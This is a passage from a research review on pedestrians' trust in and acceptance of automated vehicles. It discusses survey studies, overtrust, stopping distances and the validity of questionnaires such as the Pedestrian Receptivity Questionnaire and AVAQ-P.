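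- Lena trusts robotaxis completely but won't cross a four-lane road in front of one, because people drive the cars in the other lanes. Her trust is high and her perceived safety is low.
- Hugo doesn't trust robotaxis at all. He feels safe walking in front of one that is stuck in a traffic jam.
- Joy trusts the cars and feels safe near them, but thinks they don't belong in her street, where drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first by waving. She would score low only on compatibility.

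The surveys' definitions of trust and safety are harder to separate. Motamedi and colleagues define trust partly as how comfortable a person would feel about crossing in front of the car, or about a loved one doing so. Their definition of safety covers how risky crossing would be and how safe the person feels around the cars. These definitions overlap because someone who is comfortable with a loved one crossing is unlikely to think that crossing is risky.

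### Does trust predict crossing?

In *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) added trust to TPB. In an online survey, they asked 493 people in Australia about crossing in front of fully automated and human-driven cars in risky situations. Most respondents had probably never encountered a driverless car. Trust and the TPB constructs were all significant positive predictors of intention. In some of the risky scenarios, respondents were more willing to cross in front of the automated car than the human-driven one.

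General boldness can't explain the greater willingness to cross in front of automated cars, because the survey covered both automated and conventional cars. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *Wait or cross?* that the Australian respondents also trusted the automated cars more, saw less risk in crossing in front of them and viewed doing so more favourably. Motamedi and colleagues add that respondents expected the automated cars to give way more readily. Respondents had little evidence for that expectation, so their greater willingness to cross may have been good judgement or a mistake.

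Pedestrians who trust a vehicle more are not always more willing to cross in front of it. Ye and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in Delft by Nuñez Velasco and others (2019), in which 55 participants encountered vehicles that differed in appearance. Those who recognised the vehicle as automated trusted it more but were less inclined to cross.

Ye and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 603 people in China, in which they recorded crossing decisions instead of ratings. Participants watched a virtual-reality video of nine automated trucks driving past in a row at 20 km/h. The gaps between the trucks grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they would cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about one in ten accepted 3 seconds or less.

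Trust in automated trucks had no significant direct effect on the size of the gap people accepted (−0.02). People with more trust perceived less risk (−0.17), and people who perceived less risk accepted shorter gaps (0.49). The indirect effect of trust through perceived risk was therefore −0.08, meaning that one standard deviation more trust corresponded to a gap only 0.08 standard deviations shorter.

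The order of the questions weakens the case that perceived risk caused the decision. Participants rated their trust before the video and the risk after pressing the button, so someone who had waited for a long gap may have called the crossing risky because she had waited. The trust items were about automated trucks in general, and general attitudes tend to predict specific behaviour poorly. The sample was 75% male and 79% under 35, so it underrepresented groups such as older women.

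### Trust before the first encounter

Scales for trust in automation mostly come from research on users. Zhou and colleagues point out that pedestrians' trust may develop differently because pedestrians don't use the system. To find out what this trust consists of, they interviewed 36 people in China, aged 21 to 61, who had just encountered a virtual Waymo car while wearing a headset. Half the participants had used a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's.

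The researchers looked for two kinds of attributes in the answers. The first kind concerns performance, such as whether the car is reliable and predictable. The second comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral concerns, such as care versus harm, or respect for authority versus subversion. For a car, respecting authority could mean obeying traffic rules.

Zhou (2024), in *Investigating pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, a doctoral thesis, reports eight attributes from the interviews and a questionnaire built on them. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) presents the questionnaire, which measures trust before any encounter. Among 436 pedestrians, seven constructs helped to predict initial trust:

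- propensity to trust
- reliability, dependability and competence, as one construct
- predictability
- familiarity
- care as opposed to harm
- authority as opposed to subversion
- sanctity as opposed to degradation, which is Haidt's term for concerns about purity

Liberty as opposed to oppression came up in the interviews but is not among the seven.

Propensity to trust is a trait of the person, so someone who scores high on it will probably trust other new machines too. The other constructs are views of the car, and a company could change some of them by changing how its cars drive. A single question on trust would mix the trait with these views. However, the seven constructs predict trust as respondents report it in the same questionnaire, which does not show whether people with high scores step into the road earlier.

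### Four added constructs in one model

Motamedi and colleagues added safety, trust, compatibility and understanding to TPB. Their 212 respondents came from research contacts, social media, conferences and professional forums, and were 29 years old on average. They watched a two-minute video about Level 5 vehicles and then rated 33 statements on a scale of 1 to 5, with four statements for each construct and one repeated as a check. The researchers do not say when they ran the survey.

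Respondents were lukewarm about safety. They averaged 3.05 on feeling safe crossing in front of the cars and 2.79 on whether crossing would involve minimal risk. They were slightly sceptical on the comparison with human-driven cars (2.85), unlike Zhao and colleagues' respondents. They clearly rejected doing something distracting while crossing (1.89).

In the structural equation model, the four added constructs affect attitude, control and social information, which in turn affect crossing intention. The next table shows the paths to attitude and control. Asterisks mark the significant ones.

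| Added construct | Path to attitude | Path to control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.542* | 0.359* |
| Trust | 0.211* | 0.052 |
| Compatibility | 0.097 | 0.255* |
| Understanding | 0.110* | 0.203* |

Attitude has by far the largest path coefficient to intention (0.647). The published correlations imply that attitude, control and social information together explain about 79% of the variance in intention, compared with the 46% that TPB explained in Australia. The difference is mostly due to attitude's very high correlation with intention.

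Safety has the largest path coefficients to both attitude and control, and Motamedi and colleagues conclude that it is the most influential of the added factors. They advise manufacturers to prioritize safety features that pedestrians can see. Their conclusion about safety holds only if the questionnaire measures it separately from trust, attitude and the other constructs.

### Are these different beliefs?

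The Fornell-Larcker check requires the square root of a construct's average variance extracted to be larger than its correlation with every other construct. Motamedi and colleagues report that their constructs pass this check, but their own figures contradict this.

| Construct | Square root of average variance extracted | Highest correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.885 | 0.887 (attitude) | Fails |
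| Trust | 0.833 | 0.845 (safety) | Fails |
| Control | 0.709 | 0.768 (safety) | Fails |
| Compatibility | 0.787 | 0.799 (safety) | Fails |
| Understanding | 0.785 | 0.807 (safety) | Fails |
| Attitude | 0.910 | 0.887 (safety) | Passes |
| Intention | 0.880 | 0.863 (attitude) | Passes |
| Social information | 0.752 | 0.476 (intention) | Passes |

Safety fails by only 0.002 and could easily pass in another sample. The margin for control is much larger. Ten of the 28 pairs of constructs fail on at least one side, and five of those pairs include safety. The figure for trust seems to leave out one of the four trust items, which had a loading of only 0.25. Including that item would lower the square root to about 0.73.

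The overlap is even clearer after correcting for measurement error, with correlations of about 1.0 between perceived safety and trust and 0.97 between perceived safety and attitude. Part of the overlap with attitude comes from the definitions, because attitude includes the belief that the cars would make roads safer for everyone.

In an earlier study, *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity*, Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017) surveyed 482 Americans. They similarly began with items on trust, compatibility and other constructs, and ended with three factors, none of which was trust.

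The constructs don't have to overlap this much. In Ye and colleagues' truck experiment, trust and perceived risk passed the same check. The trust items were about automated trucks in general, whereas the risk items were about a crossing that participants had just watched. Respondents with no particular street in mind may only be able to report how they feel about the cars.

### Which factor matters most

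The overlap makes the ranking of the factors unreliable. The second column of the next table gives each construct's total effect on intention in the model, and the third gives its correlation with intention.

| Added construct | Total effect on intention | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.43 | 0.828 |
| Trust | 0.17 | 0.831 |
| Compatibility | 0.16 | 0.787 |
| Understanding | 0.13 | 0.772 |

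In the model, perceived safety seems to matter two and a half times as much as trust, yet the two correlate equally strongly with intention. When predictors overlap this much, small differences between them, such as how well each is measured, decide which one gets more weight. Cronbach's alpha is 0.91 for perceived safety and 0.78 for trust, so the trust measure contains more random error.

This error affects the relative weights of safety and trust. When they are the only predictors of attitude, their weights are 0.66 for safety and 0.27 for trust. If the trust scale were as reliable as the safety scale, its correlations would be about 8% higher, and the weights would be 0.44 for safety and 0.50 for trust. The correction is smaller with composite reliability, another measure that Motamedi and colleagues report, and the weights are then 0.58 for safety and 0.35 for trust. Which predictor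 has the larger weight therefore depends on which estimate of error is used.

The apparent importance of trust and safety also depends on which paths the researchers include in the model. In their model, trust can influence intention only through attitude, control and social information. The published correlations imply that a direct path from trust to intention would have a weight of about 0.28, compared with 0.17 for control. A direct path from safety would have a weight of only 0.13, which would not be significant with 212 people. With these direct paths, a researcher could have concluded from the same answers that trust matters more than safety.

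Making safety features visible may still be good advice, but the survey doesn't show whether it would do more for pedestrians than making the cars easier to understand. An experiment could separate trust from perceived safety by changing one thing at a time. For example, researchers could show all participants the same street and tell only half of them the car's crash record, which should affect trust. Or they could keep the car the same and vary its distance, which should affect perceived safety.

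### Too much trust

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for a day and ran aground. Similarly, a driver who overtrusts a Level 3 car may be asleep when it signals him to take over. A robotaxi passenger never has to take over, so the main effect of more trust is that she rides more often.

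More trust in automated cars can lead pedestrians to step out too soon. Zhou and colleagues describe overtrust as underestimating how likely the car is to malfunction or how bad the consequences would be, and give the example of believing that the cars will always stop. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, notes researchers' predictions that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around such cars and so take more risks.

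The belief that an automated car will always stop can be wrong because the software fails to respond or because the car is too close to brake in time. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs about 11 metres to stop. If the car is less than 24 metres away, a pedestrian crossing at 1.2 metres per second depends on it to notice her and respond. If it is less than 11 metres away, it cannot stop before it reaches her, even if the software works perfectly. At 50 km/h, these distances increase to 41 and 26 metres. A good safety record is a reason to trust the software, but not to expect the car to stop in less than its stopping distance.

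Experience with automated vehicles tends to raise trust in them. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people in China repeatedly cross a road in a robotaxi zone for 20 minutes. The crossing had no traffic light, and a Level 4 car from Pony AI kept driving through. Participants believed the car was fully unmanned, although a safety driver, who never intervened, sat in front. The car always responded safely, and participants trusted the vehicles more afterwards.

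Participants who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without watching the traffic, trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people came to trust the cars because their mistakes had no bad consequences. But in the final statistical model, mistakes are associated with higher trust overall, not with a larger rise in trust during the experiment, so the careless participants probably trusted the cars more from the start. Similarly, people in Ye and colleagues' experiment who reported more mistakes saw less risk in crossing in front of the trucks. If the least careful pedestrians are also the most trusting, a campaign to raise everyone's trust would increase the trust of people who need to be more cautious.

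### How much trust is right

Lee and See hold that trust should match what the machine can do, which they call calibration. By that standard, pedestrians' acceptance should rise as automated vehicles improve and fall if they get worse.

Pedestrians can't calibrate their trust by experience alone, because serious failures are rare. If cars have stopped for a pedestrian on all n of her crossings, the highest failure rate compatible with her experience is about 3/n (at the 95% level). After 40 crossings, that is roughly 7%. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, she would need 30,000 uneventful crossings, or 41 years at two a day. Even then, she would have learned only about failures that affect one car at a time. Pedestrians in Wuhan could not have foreseen from their own crossings that about a hundred vehicles would go out of control at the same time. To calibrate their trust, pedestrians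 need operators' failure records in a form they can understand.

Calibration also depends on resolution, Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A pedestrian with poor resolution trusts a robotaxi and a car with a simple driver-assistance system almost equally, although the second may not brake for her at all. She may also trust a vehicle as much on an unlit road at night as at a zebra crossing in daylight.

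Pedestrians should arguably trust an automated car slightly less than its real reliability warrants. A pedestrian who waits for a car that would have stopped loses a few seconds, but one who walks in front of a car that doesn't stop may be killed, so too much caution is the less harmful mistake when she is unsure how reliable the car is. Zhou and colleagues object that distrust hinders adoption and so delays the cars' benefits. That delay mainly harms companies and future passengers, although distrust also harms pedestrians who avoid whole streets because of the cars.

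Researchers can't identify overtrust from a trust score or a crossing score unless they also measure the car's actual reliability. They could come closer by describing a car at a given distance and speed, by day or by night, and asking survey respondents how many times in 1,000 it would fail to stop. They could then compare the answers with the operator's record in the same conditions.

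## Questionnaires built for pedestrians

Most surveys of pedestrians rely on a few items borrowed from studies of drivers and reworded. Two research groups instead developed full questionnaires for people on foot. The Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire (2017) comes from the United States, and researchers have since tested it in France. The Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians, or AVAQ-P (2025), comes from a Dutch and German team. Both are meant to measure acceptance as a whole, whereas the scale in *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* measures only initial trust. Each group decided which beliefs to ask about, wrote the items, and used the answers to find out which items belong together, and both ended up with different constructs from the ones they had planned.

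### Sixteen items written for five constructs

Deb's doctoral dissertation, *Pedestrians' Receptivity Toward Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), draws on TAM, TPB and later models of how people accept car technology. Deb judged UTAUT's four predictors unsuitable for research on crossing a road and chose attitude towards the cars, social norm, trust, system effectiveness (how well the car detects pedestrians and stops for them) and compatibility.

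She asked 500 people living in the United States to respond to 16 items through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 482 who passed two attention checks. No driverless taxi service was open to the general public at the time. The table shows half the items, some shortened. The third column gives the share of respondents who agreed at least somewhat, and the last gives the factor each item loaded on and its loading.

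| Item | Written for | Agreed | Factor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars will make the roads safer | Attitude | 61% | Safety (0.87) |
| The cars can correctly detect pedestrians | Effectiveness | 66% | Safety (0.62) |
| People important to me trust the cars | Social norm | 38% | Safety (0.51) |
| I would feel safe crossing in front of the cars | Attitude | 48% | Interaction (0.70) |
| I would be comfortable if my loved ones crossed | Trust | 42% | Interaction (0.71) |
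| People who influence me would think I should cross | Social norm | 21% | Interaction (0.76) |
| The traffic infrastructure supports the launch of the cars | Compatibility | 38% | Compatibility (0.86) |
| The cars are compatible with transport in my area | Compatibility | 37% | Compatibility (0.87) |

Respondents had a more favorable view of automated cars in general than of walking in front of one. Only 24% said they would feel more comfortable checking their phone or talking while crossing in front of an automated car than in front of an ordinary one.

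Deb ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and found three clusters instead of the five she had planned. The items on attitude, social norm and effectiveness did not stay together. Items about the cars and their effect on traffic formed one cluster, which she called safety. Items about crossing in front of a car, including all three on trust, formed another, which she called interaction. Only compatibility remained a separate cluster, largely as planned. She dropped one item, on whether dealing with the cars would take little mental effort, because it fitted none of the clusters.

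The split between safety and interaction resembles the distinction between approving of the cars and intending to cross in front of them. The name "safety" is a little misleading, because that cluster also includes the statement that the cars will improve the transport system as a whole.

Deb then checked the three factors with a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher fixes in advance which items belong to which factor and tests how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations in the data. A common measure of misfit is the root mean square error of approximation:

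RMSEA = √((χ²/df − 1) / (N − 1))

Here χ² measures the gap between the model and the data, df is the number of degrees of freedom, and N is the number of respondents. A smaller RMSEA means a better fit, and Deb treated values from 0.06 to 0.08 as acceptable. Her model's χ² was 227.78 with 81 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of 0.061.

That result overstates how well the model fits. Deb appears to have used the same 482 people to find the clusters and to confirm them, which is a weaker test than using a new sample because the second analysis was unlikely to contradict the first. She also improved the fit by letting six pairs of items share variance that the factors do not explain, on the grounds that their wording was similar.

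### What the three scores predict

Respondents also answered two questions on five-point scales, one about what they would do at a crosswalk with an automated car approaching and the other about how accepting they would be of driverless vehicles in their area. Deb averaged the items in each cluster and used the three averages to predict the answers. Asterisks mark significant coefficients.

| Score | Crossing in front of the car | Accepting the cars in the area |
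|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.44* | 1.28* |
| Interaction | 0.58* | 0.39* |
| Compatibility | 0.03 | 0.25* |

These are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, so they refer to odds. If two people have the same interaction and compatibility scores, the one who scores a point higher on safety has e^1.28, or 3.6, times the odds of giving a more accepting answer about her area. Someone with an even chance of choosing one of the two most accepting answers would have a 78% chance with one more point on safety.

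The difference between safety and interaction as predictors of crossing is small enough to be due to chance, but safety clearly matters more for acceptance in the area. Crossing and acceptance were therefore associated with different beliefs among the same people, which supports treating them as separate outcomes. However, part of this pattern follows from the wording. The interaction items are mostly about crossing and the safety items mostly about the cars in general, so each score best predicts the question it most resembles, as Ajzen's rule about matching measures would suggest.

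Men scored higher than women on all three scales, and people who like to try new technology scored higher than those who do not. Respondents aged 18 to 30 scored higher than older ones on interaction and compatibility. Deb also gave respondents a questionnaire about their behaviour as pedestrians, and those who reported more errors, lapses and aggression had higher interaction scores. The abstract of the published article, *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity*, lists violations of traffic rules instead of errors. Either way, a high interaction score may partly reflect careless walking.

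### The same questions in French

Gronier, Schwartz and Latour (2022), in *French Adaptation and Validation of the Pedestrian Receptivity Questionnaire*, had two bilingual experts translate the items separately and then agree on a common version. They recruited respondents through their own networks and analysed 584 questionnaires. The respondents were 32 years old on average, and nearly two thirds were women.

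Their principal component analysis also found three clusters, but the items fell into them differently.

| Items written for | American answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Two in safety, three in interaction | General cluster |
| Trust | Interaction | General cluster |
| Effectiveness | One in safety, one dropped | General cluster |
| Social norm | One in safety, two in interaction | Cluster of its own |
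| Compatibility | Cluster of its own | Cluster of its own |

One item, about whether the cars will interact effectively with other vehicles and pedestrians, fits both effectiveness and compatibility, but it was in the compatibility cluster in both countries.

Gronier and colleagues then ran confirmatory analyses of three models: their own three clusters, Deb's three factors, and Deb's original five constructs. The five-construct model met most of their criteria, so they recommend scoring the questionnaire that way. However, its χ² was 4.87 times the degrees of freedom, and they wanted less than 3. By the formula above, that corresponds to an RMSEA of about 0.081, compared with their limit of 0.08.

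Dommes and others (2024) tested the questionnaire on another French sample. According to Nordhoff and colleagues, Dommes's team could reproduce neither Deb's three factors nor the five, and instead found factors for positive attitude, social norms and compatibility. Judging by their names, these resemble the three clusters in the other French sample. The two French studies may therefore differ more in how they analysed the answers than in the answers themselves.

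### Why one questionnaire has several structures

The figures suggest that the American and French results differ for a simpler reason than national differences in how people think about automated cars. A cluster's eigenvalue shows how much variance it accounts for, counted in items, so a cluster with an eigenvalue of 1 explains no more than a single item would. Researchers usually keep only clusters with eigenvalues above 1. In the French data, before the statistical adjustment that makes clusters easier to interpret, the general cluster had an eigenvalue of about 8.1 out of 16. The other two had 1.4 and 1.2, both close to the cutoff.

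Half the variance comes from one general tendency to answer favourably or unfavourably, much as de Winter and Nordhoff found among drivers. Each of the smaller clusters explains little more variance than a single item, so a change in the sample or the translation can move an item from one cluster to another.

The translation changed some items. In one of Deb's items, the cars are compatible with all aspects of the transport system in the respondent's area. In the French version, they will be able to work with all types of transport and their infrastructure in the region. An American whose town is not ready for the cars could therefore disagree, while a French respondent in the same situation could agree because the region might be ready one day.

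An exploratory factor analysis groups items that receive similar answers, whereas a confirmatory analysis can keep them separate if the researcher specifies separate factors. A model with five factors has more free parameters than one with three, so it usually fits better. If attitude and trust correlate at 0.95, a model that separates them may fit better than one that merges them, even though respondents answered both in nearly the same way. Good fit is therefore weak evidence that pedestrians hold five distinct beliefs.

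The choice of structure also changes the scores. Suppose Camille answers 6 to the six interaction items about herself and her loved ones, but 2 to the two about what other people would think. Deb's scoring gives her an interaction score of (6 × 6 + 2 × 2) / 8, or 5. Paul, who answers 5 to every item, gets the same score. A separate social norm score would distinguish them, with 2 for Camille and 5 for Paul. Researchers who compare interaction scores across countries may therefore be comparing different mixtures of beliefs. Chang and colleagues, for example, used Deb's three scores in their robotaxi experiment in China.

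Compatibility is the most stable part of the questionnaire, since it appeared in every analysis, but it is also the construct that did not help predict crossing.

Some of Deb's other results did not replicate in France either. Receptivity hardly varied with age and did not correlate significantly with any kind of risky walking. Gronier and colleagues conclude that receptivity and risky walking may not be directly related. The correlations may instead be missing because they measured risky walking less reliably. The French items on errors had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.53, compared with 0.73 in the American version, and random measurement error weakens correlations.

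### A questionnaire based on needs

Nordhoff and colleagues criticized earlier questionnaires for pedestrians because they covered only a few factors, most dealt only with crossing, and none linked acceptance to what pedestrians need. In the preprint *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a pyramid of needs for people inside and outside the vehicle. The AVAQ-P applies this idea to pedestrians.

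The pyramid comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who argued in 1943 that people pursue higher needs, such as esteem, mainly once they have satisfied lower ones, such as food and safety. Nordhoff and colleagues left out bodily needs and arranged the rest in five layers. The layers, from bottom to top, are safety and trust, performance expectancy, comfort and pleasure, social influence, and well-being.

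The researchers wrote 35 items, drawing some from surveys of drivers and Deb's questionnaire, and others from interviews with Tesla drivers and with Americans who had encountered driverless cars on the street. Nine more items measured affinity for technology interaction, or how actively a person seeks out new technical systems ("I like trying out the functions of new technical systems"). About 20 colleagues checked the wording. The researchers translated the questions into German with Google Translate and corrected the translation themselves.

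Respondents answered online between August and October 2023. They completed the acceptance items before and after watching five training clips and twelve test clips of about ten seconds each. The clips showed an automated car approaching in a space without strict traffic rules. In some clips, the car gave way, had a light band that signalled its intention, or met another pedestrian. Of the 155 people who finished, 136 passed the quality checks. Their average age was 32, and 24% said they had experienced an automated vehicle, for instance on a test ride.

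### What was left of the pyramid

A principal component analysis of the 44 items gave seven components: performance expectancy, affinity for technology, attentiveness, trust, social influence, detection by the vehicle, and intention. Attentiveness and trust dropped out in the confirmatory analysis, leaving five factors and 24 items.

The layers of the pyramid did not remain separate constructs. The final performance expectancy factor has ten items, but only one, about travelling more easily, came from the layer of that name. Four came from comfort and pleasure, three from safety and two from well-being. The items on getting to work faster and on whether the cars would be more useful than human-driven ones were dropped. The remaining items mostly measure whether people expect walking to be safer and more pleasant, so "performance expectancy" means something different here than it does for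 drivers.

Trust had ten items, more than any other need. Three of them, including "I would trust the automated vehicle", merged with performance expectancy and were then dropped. Three others, about stepping out on purpose, paying no attention to the cars, and giving way to them, formed the component that the researchers called trust. People might agree with the first two of these because they trust the cars or because they are reckless. No item in the final questionnaire mentions trust.

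Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether pedestrians' needs form a hierarchy. If the needs do form a hierarchy, one would expect comfort to matter mainly to people who already feel safe. Testing this would require separate measures of comfort and safety, which the answers did not provide.

### Expecting the car to notice you

The acceptance theories for users have no construct for detection because, unlike a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, a passenger does not need the car to notice her before she gets in. Deb included an item on detection, but it merged into the safety factor. In the AVAQ-P, two items formed a separate factor, one on whether respondents expect the car to recognise them correctly and one on whether they expect it to stop when they want to cross.

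Detection also differed from general goodwill towards the cars. Before the clips, it correlated at only 0.14 with performance expectancy but at 0.31 with the intention to share the road. The published correlation table evidently swaps the row labels for detection and affinity for technology, because each row's diagonal figure matches the other construct. Based on these correlations, adding detection to performance expectancy, social influence and affinity for technology raises the explained variance by about three percentage points.

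Both items in this factor begin "I expect the automated vehicle to", whereas nearly all the performance expectancy items begin "If the other vehicles around me were automated", so some of the separation between the two factors may come from the wording.

"Expect" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either predict or demand. A pedestrian who doubts the car's sensors may still insist that it ought to see her. That could explain why the average for being recognised was 5.83 out of 7, while the performance expectancy items averaged around 4. But the average for being recognised fell to 5.51 after the clips, which suggests that at least some respondents were making predictions. Seeing a car fail to slow down should not change a demand.

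Being noticed also differs from being given way to, since a car can detect a pedestrian and carry on because it has priority. Possibly for this reason, the two items fit together poorly, with loadings of 1.01 and 0.64 before the clips. Separate questions, such as "The car would notice me" and "The car would let me cross", would be clearer. Researchers could also ask about pedestrians who are harder to detect, such as one in dark clothes or one who appears from behind a parked van.

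### Before and after the clips

The table gives the standardised paths to the intention to share the road. All of them are significant.

| Predictor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Affinity for technology | 0.248 | 0.271 |
| Social influence | 0.226 | 0.276 |
| Detection by the vehicle | 0.189 | 0.141 |
| Being male | 0.196 | 0.126 |
| Age | −0.151 | −0.115 |
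| Explained variance (R²) | 0.517 | 0.669 |

Detection has the smallest path coefficient of the four constructs. This pedestrian-specific belief therefore adds to the user models but doesn't replace them, at least for sharing the road. It might matter more in a question about crossing, where being noticed is more urgent.

Affinity for technology mattered in the German survey, but personal innovativeness, a similar trait, had almost no weight in Kaye and colleagues' Australian survey. Overlap with other constructs explains this difference better than Nordhoff and colleagues' suggestion that such traits may work differently for people inside and outside the vehicle, because both surveys questioned pedestrians. Personal innovativeness overlapped with every other construct in the Australian survey. In the German survey, affinity correlated at only 0.19 with performance expectancy and 0.07 with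 social influence before the clips.

R² rose a good deal, and the first three paths in the table grew as well. Nordhoff and colleagues take the larger paths as a sign that experience influences beliefs, and suggest that showing people videos could promote acceptance. But average intention barely changed, from 4.74 before the clips to 4.76 after. The answers became more closely correlated, which can happen simply because people answer the same questions more consistently the second time. No control group answered twice without watching anything. The changes in the individual paths are also small for a sample of 136, in which each path could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

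### How far to trust the AVAQ-P

The measurement model does not fit well by the researchers' own standards. They required a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of at most 0.08. The CFI was 0.89 and the RMSEA was 0.10, both before and after the clips. The CFI measures how much better the model reproduces the data than one in which no items are related, and 1 is perfect. Only a third index, which averages the differences between the observed and implied correlations, met its threshold of 0.06.

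The loading of 1.01 is also a warning sign. The unexplained share of an item's variance is 1 minus the squared loading, which here is −0.02, and a variance cannot be negative. Such results are common when a factor has only two items and the sample is small. The detection factor is worth studying further, but researchers should not rely on its path estimate.

Nordhoff and colleagues' sample was small for a 44-item questionnaire. They had about three respondents per item, while Gronier and colleagues cite a minimum of five, or 220 people. Deb's survey had 30 per item and the French one had 36. Fit indices tend to look worse in small samples even when the model is right, so a larger survey might support the five factors.

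The paper concludes in its discussion that performance expectancy matters more to older people, and recommends telling them about the benefits of the cars, but the relevant coefficients (0.082 and 0.102) are not significant. The only significant age interaction is that affinity for technology matters less as people get older. The respondents' average age was 32 and the oldest was 67, so the survey could provide little evidence about older pedestrians anyway. The paper also reports inconsistent averages for whether respondents expected the car to stop for them after they had watched the clips. The average is 5.46 in the text but 4.29 in the table of items. The first would mean that the clips hardly affected this expectation, and the second that they greatly lowered it.

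Nordhoff and colleagues point out in the questionnaire's favour that every factor was internally consistent, with alphas between 0.74 and 0.98, and that the five factors passed the Fornell-Larcker check, which Motamedi and colleagues' constructs failed. The factors also resemble those in earlier studies of acceptance.

They acknowledge that the sample may not represent German pedestrians, that the clips showed only one kind of encounter, and that they did not compare the AVAQ-P with existing scales of pedestrians' attitudes and behaviour. They also did not check whether people give the same answers a few weeks later. Without that check, a city that surveyed its residents before and after a robotaxi launch could not tell a real change in acceptance from ordinary variation in their answers.

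## Pedestrians compared with drivers and other road users

The comparison between pedestrians and users has so far relied on separate surveys, which differ in country, year and wording as well as in who was questioned. A few researchers have asked similar questions of people in more than one role. Their respondents were generally less favourable towards automated vehicles when on foot than when in a car, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers asked the questions.

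### The same people as passengers and pedestrians

Asking the same people to answer as both pedestrians and users rules out the possibility that differences between the roles come from surveying different people. Rahman, Deb and colleagues (2019) did this in *How the older population perceives self-driving vehicles*, an online survey of 173 adults aged 60 or over. As users, respondents gave favourable ratings for attitude, trust, perceived usefulness and social norm, and they were willing to use a Level 5 vehicle. As pedestrians, they were neutral or negative about everything except usefulness.

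The exception makes sense, since pedestrians benefit from careful driving whether or not they like the cars. Trust depends more on the role, because passengers trust the car to carry them, while pedestrians trust it to notice them. A risk of this design is that people who answer the same questions from two viewpoints may look for a difference because the researchers seem to expect one.

Averages can also hide groups with opposite views. *Senior Americans' perceptions, attitudes, and safety concerns toward Autonomous Vehicles (AVs)* sorts older Americans into three clusters. One was negative both as users and as pedestrians. Another liked shared automated vehicles as users but disliked the idea of meeting them on foot, and the third had the opposite pattern. Cluster analysis always divides people into groups, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary. But the last two clusters would be hard to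 explain if acceptance as a user carried over to acceptance as a pedestrian.

### Three roles in Queensland

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, with 1,205 people in Queensland. All respondents read the same description of fully automated vehicles, then answered TPB questions worded for pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Li and colleagues don't date the survey, but it probably took place around 2020, because *Cyclists and Automated Vehicles*, a July 2020 flyer from the university's road safety centre, CARRS-Q, reports results from 314 cyclists and mentions that a similar study of pedestrians was under way. No driverless cars were available to the Australian public then.

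The table shows average scores from 1 to 7, followed by the standardised weights from a separate regression for each group.

| | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 456 | 339 | 410 |
| Average intention | 4.19 | 5.10 | 5.01 |
| Average attitude | 4.40 | 4.86 | 4.50 |
| Average norm | 3.79 | 4.24 | 3.94 |
| Average control | 5.23 | 5.08 | 4.24 |
| Weight of attitude | 0.237 | 0.229 | 0.367 |
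| Weight of norm | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.240 |
| Weight of control | 0.125 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Variance explained | 35.3% | 47.6% | 32.2% |

Pedestrians had the lowest intention to share the road, by about half a standard deviation. Norm was the strongest predictor for pedestrians and cyclists, and attitude was the strongest for drivers. Li and colleagues suggest that vulnerable road users give more thought to the opinions of people important to them.

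A norm score one point higher goes with an intention score 0.62 points higher among pedestrians and 0.29 points higher among drivers, a statistically significant difference. The unstandardised weights of attitude (0.25 for pedestrians and 0.32 for drivers) and control (0.16 and 0.13) do not differ significantly between the groups. Attitude is therefore the strongest predictor for drivers because norm has a smaller weight than it does for pedestrians, and there is little evidence that attitude has a larger one.

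TPB explained about as much variance for pedestrians as for drivers. The three-point difference in R² is well within chance for samples of this size. TPB explained more variance for cyclists, perhaps partly because they answered the items on norm and control more consistently than pedestrians did.

The drivers in this survey drove ordinary cars and encountered automated vehicles from outside, as pedestrians do, so none of the three groups used automated vehicles. TPB explained 32% of the variance for these drivers, compared with at least 58% in the earlier three-country survey of drivers who imagined using a Level 4 car. The surveys differ in other ways too, but these figures suggest that how well TPB works may depend more on whether people are inside or outside the automated vehicle than on whether they are walking or driving.

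### Crossing in front or driving nearby

Li and colleagues asked pedestrians mostly about crossing in front of the cars, and drivers about driving on roads where the cars are present. Crossing means stepping into a vehicle's path, whereas drivers need only carry on driving. The lower average for pedestrians could therefore come from being a pedestrian or from the situation they were asked about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the crossing questions may have made pedestrians see more risk, but they defend asking about crossing because that is when pedestrians in Australia deal directly with motor vehicles.

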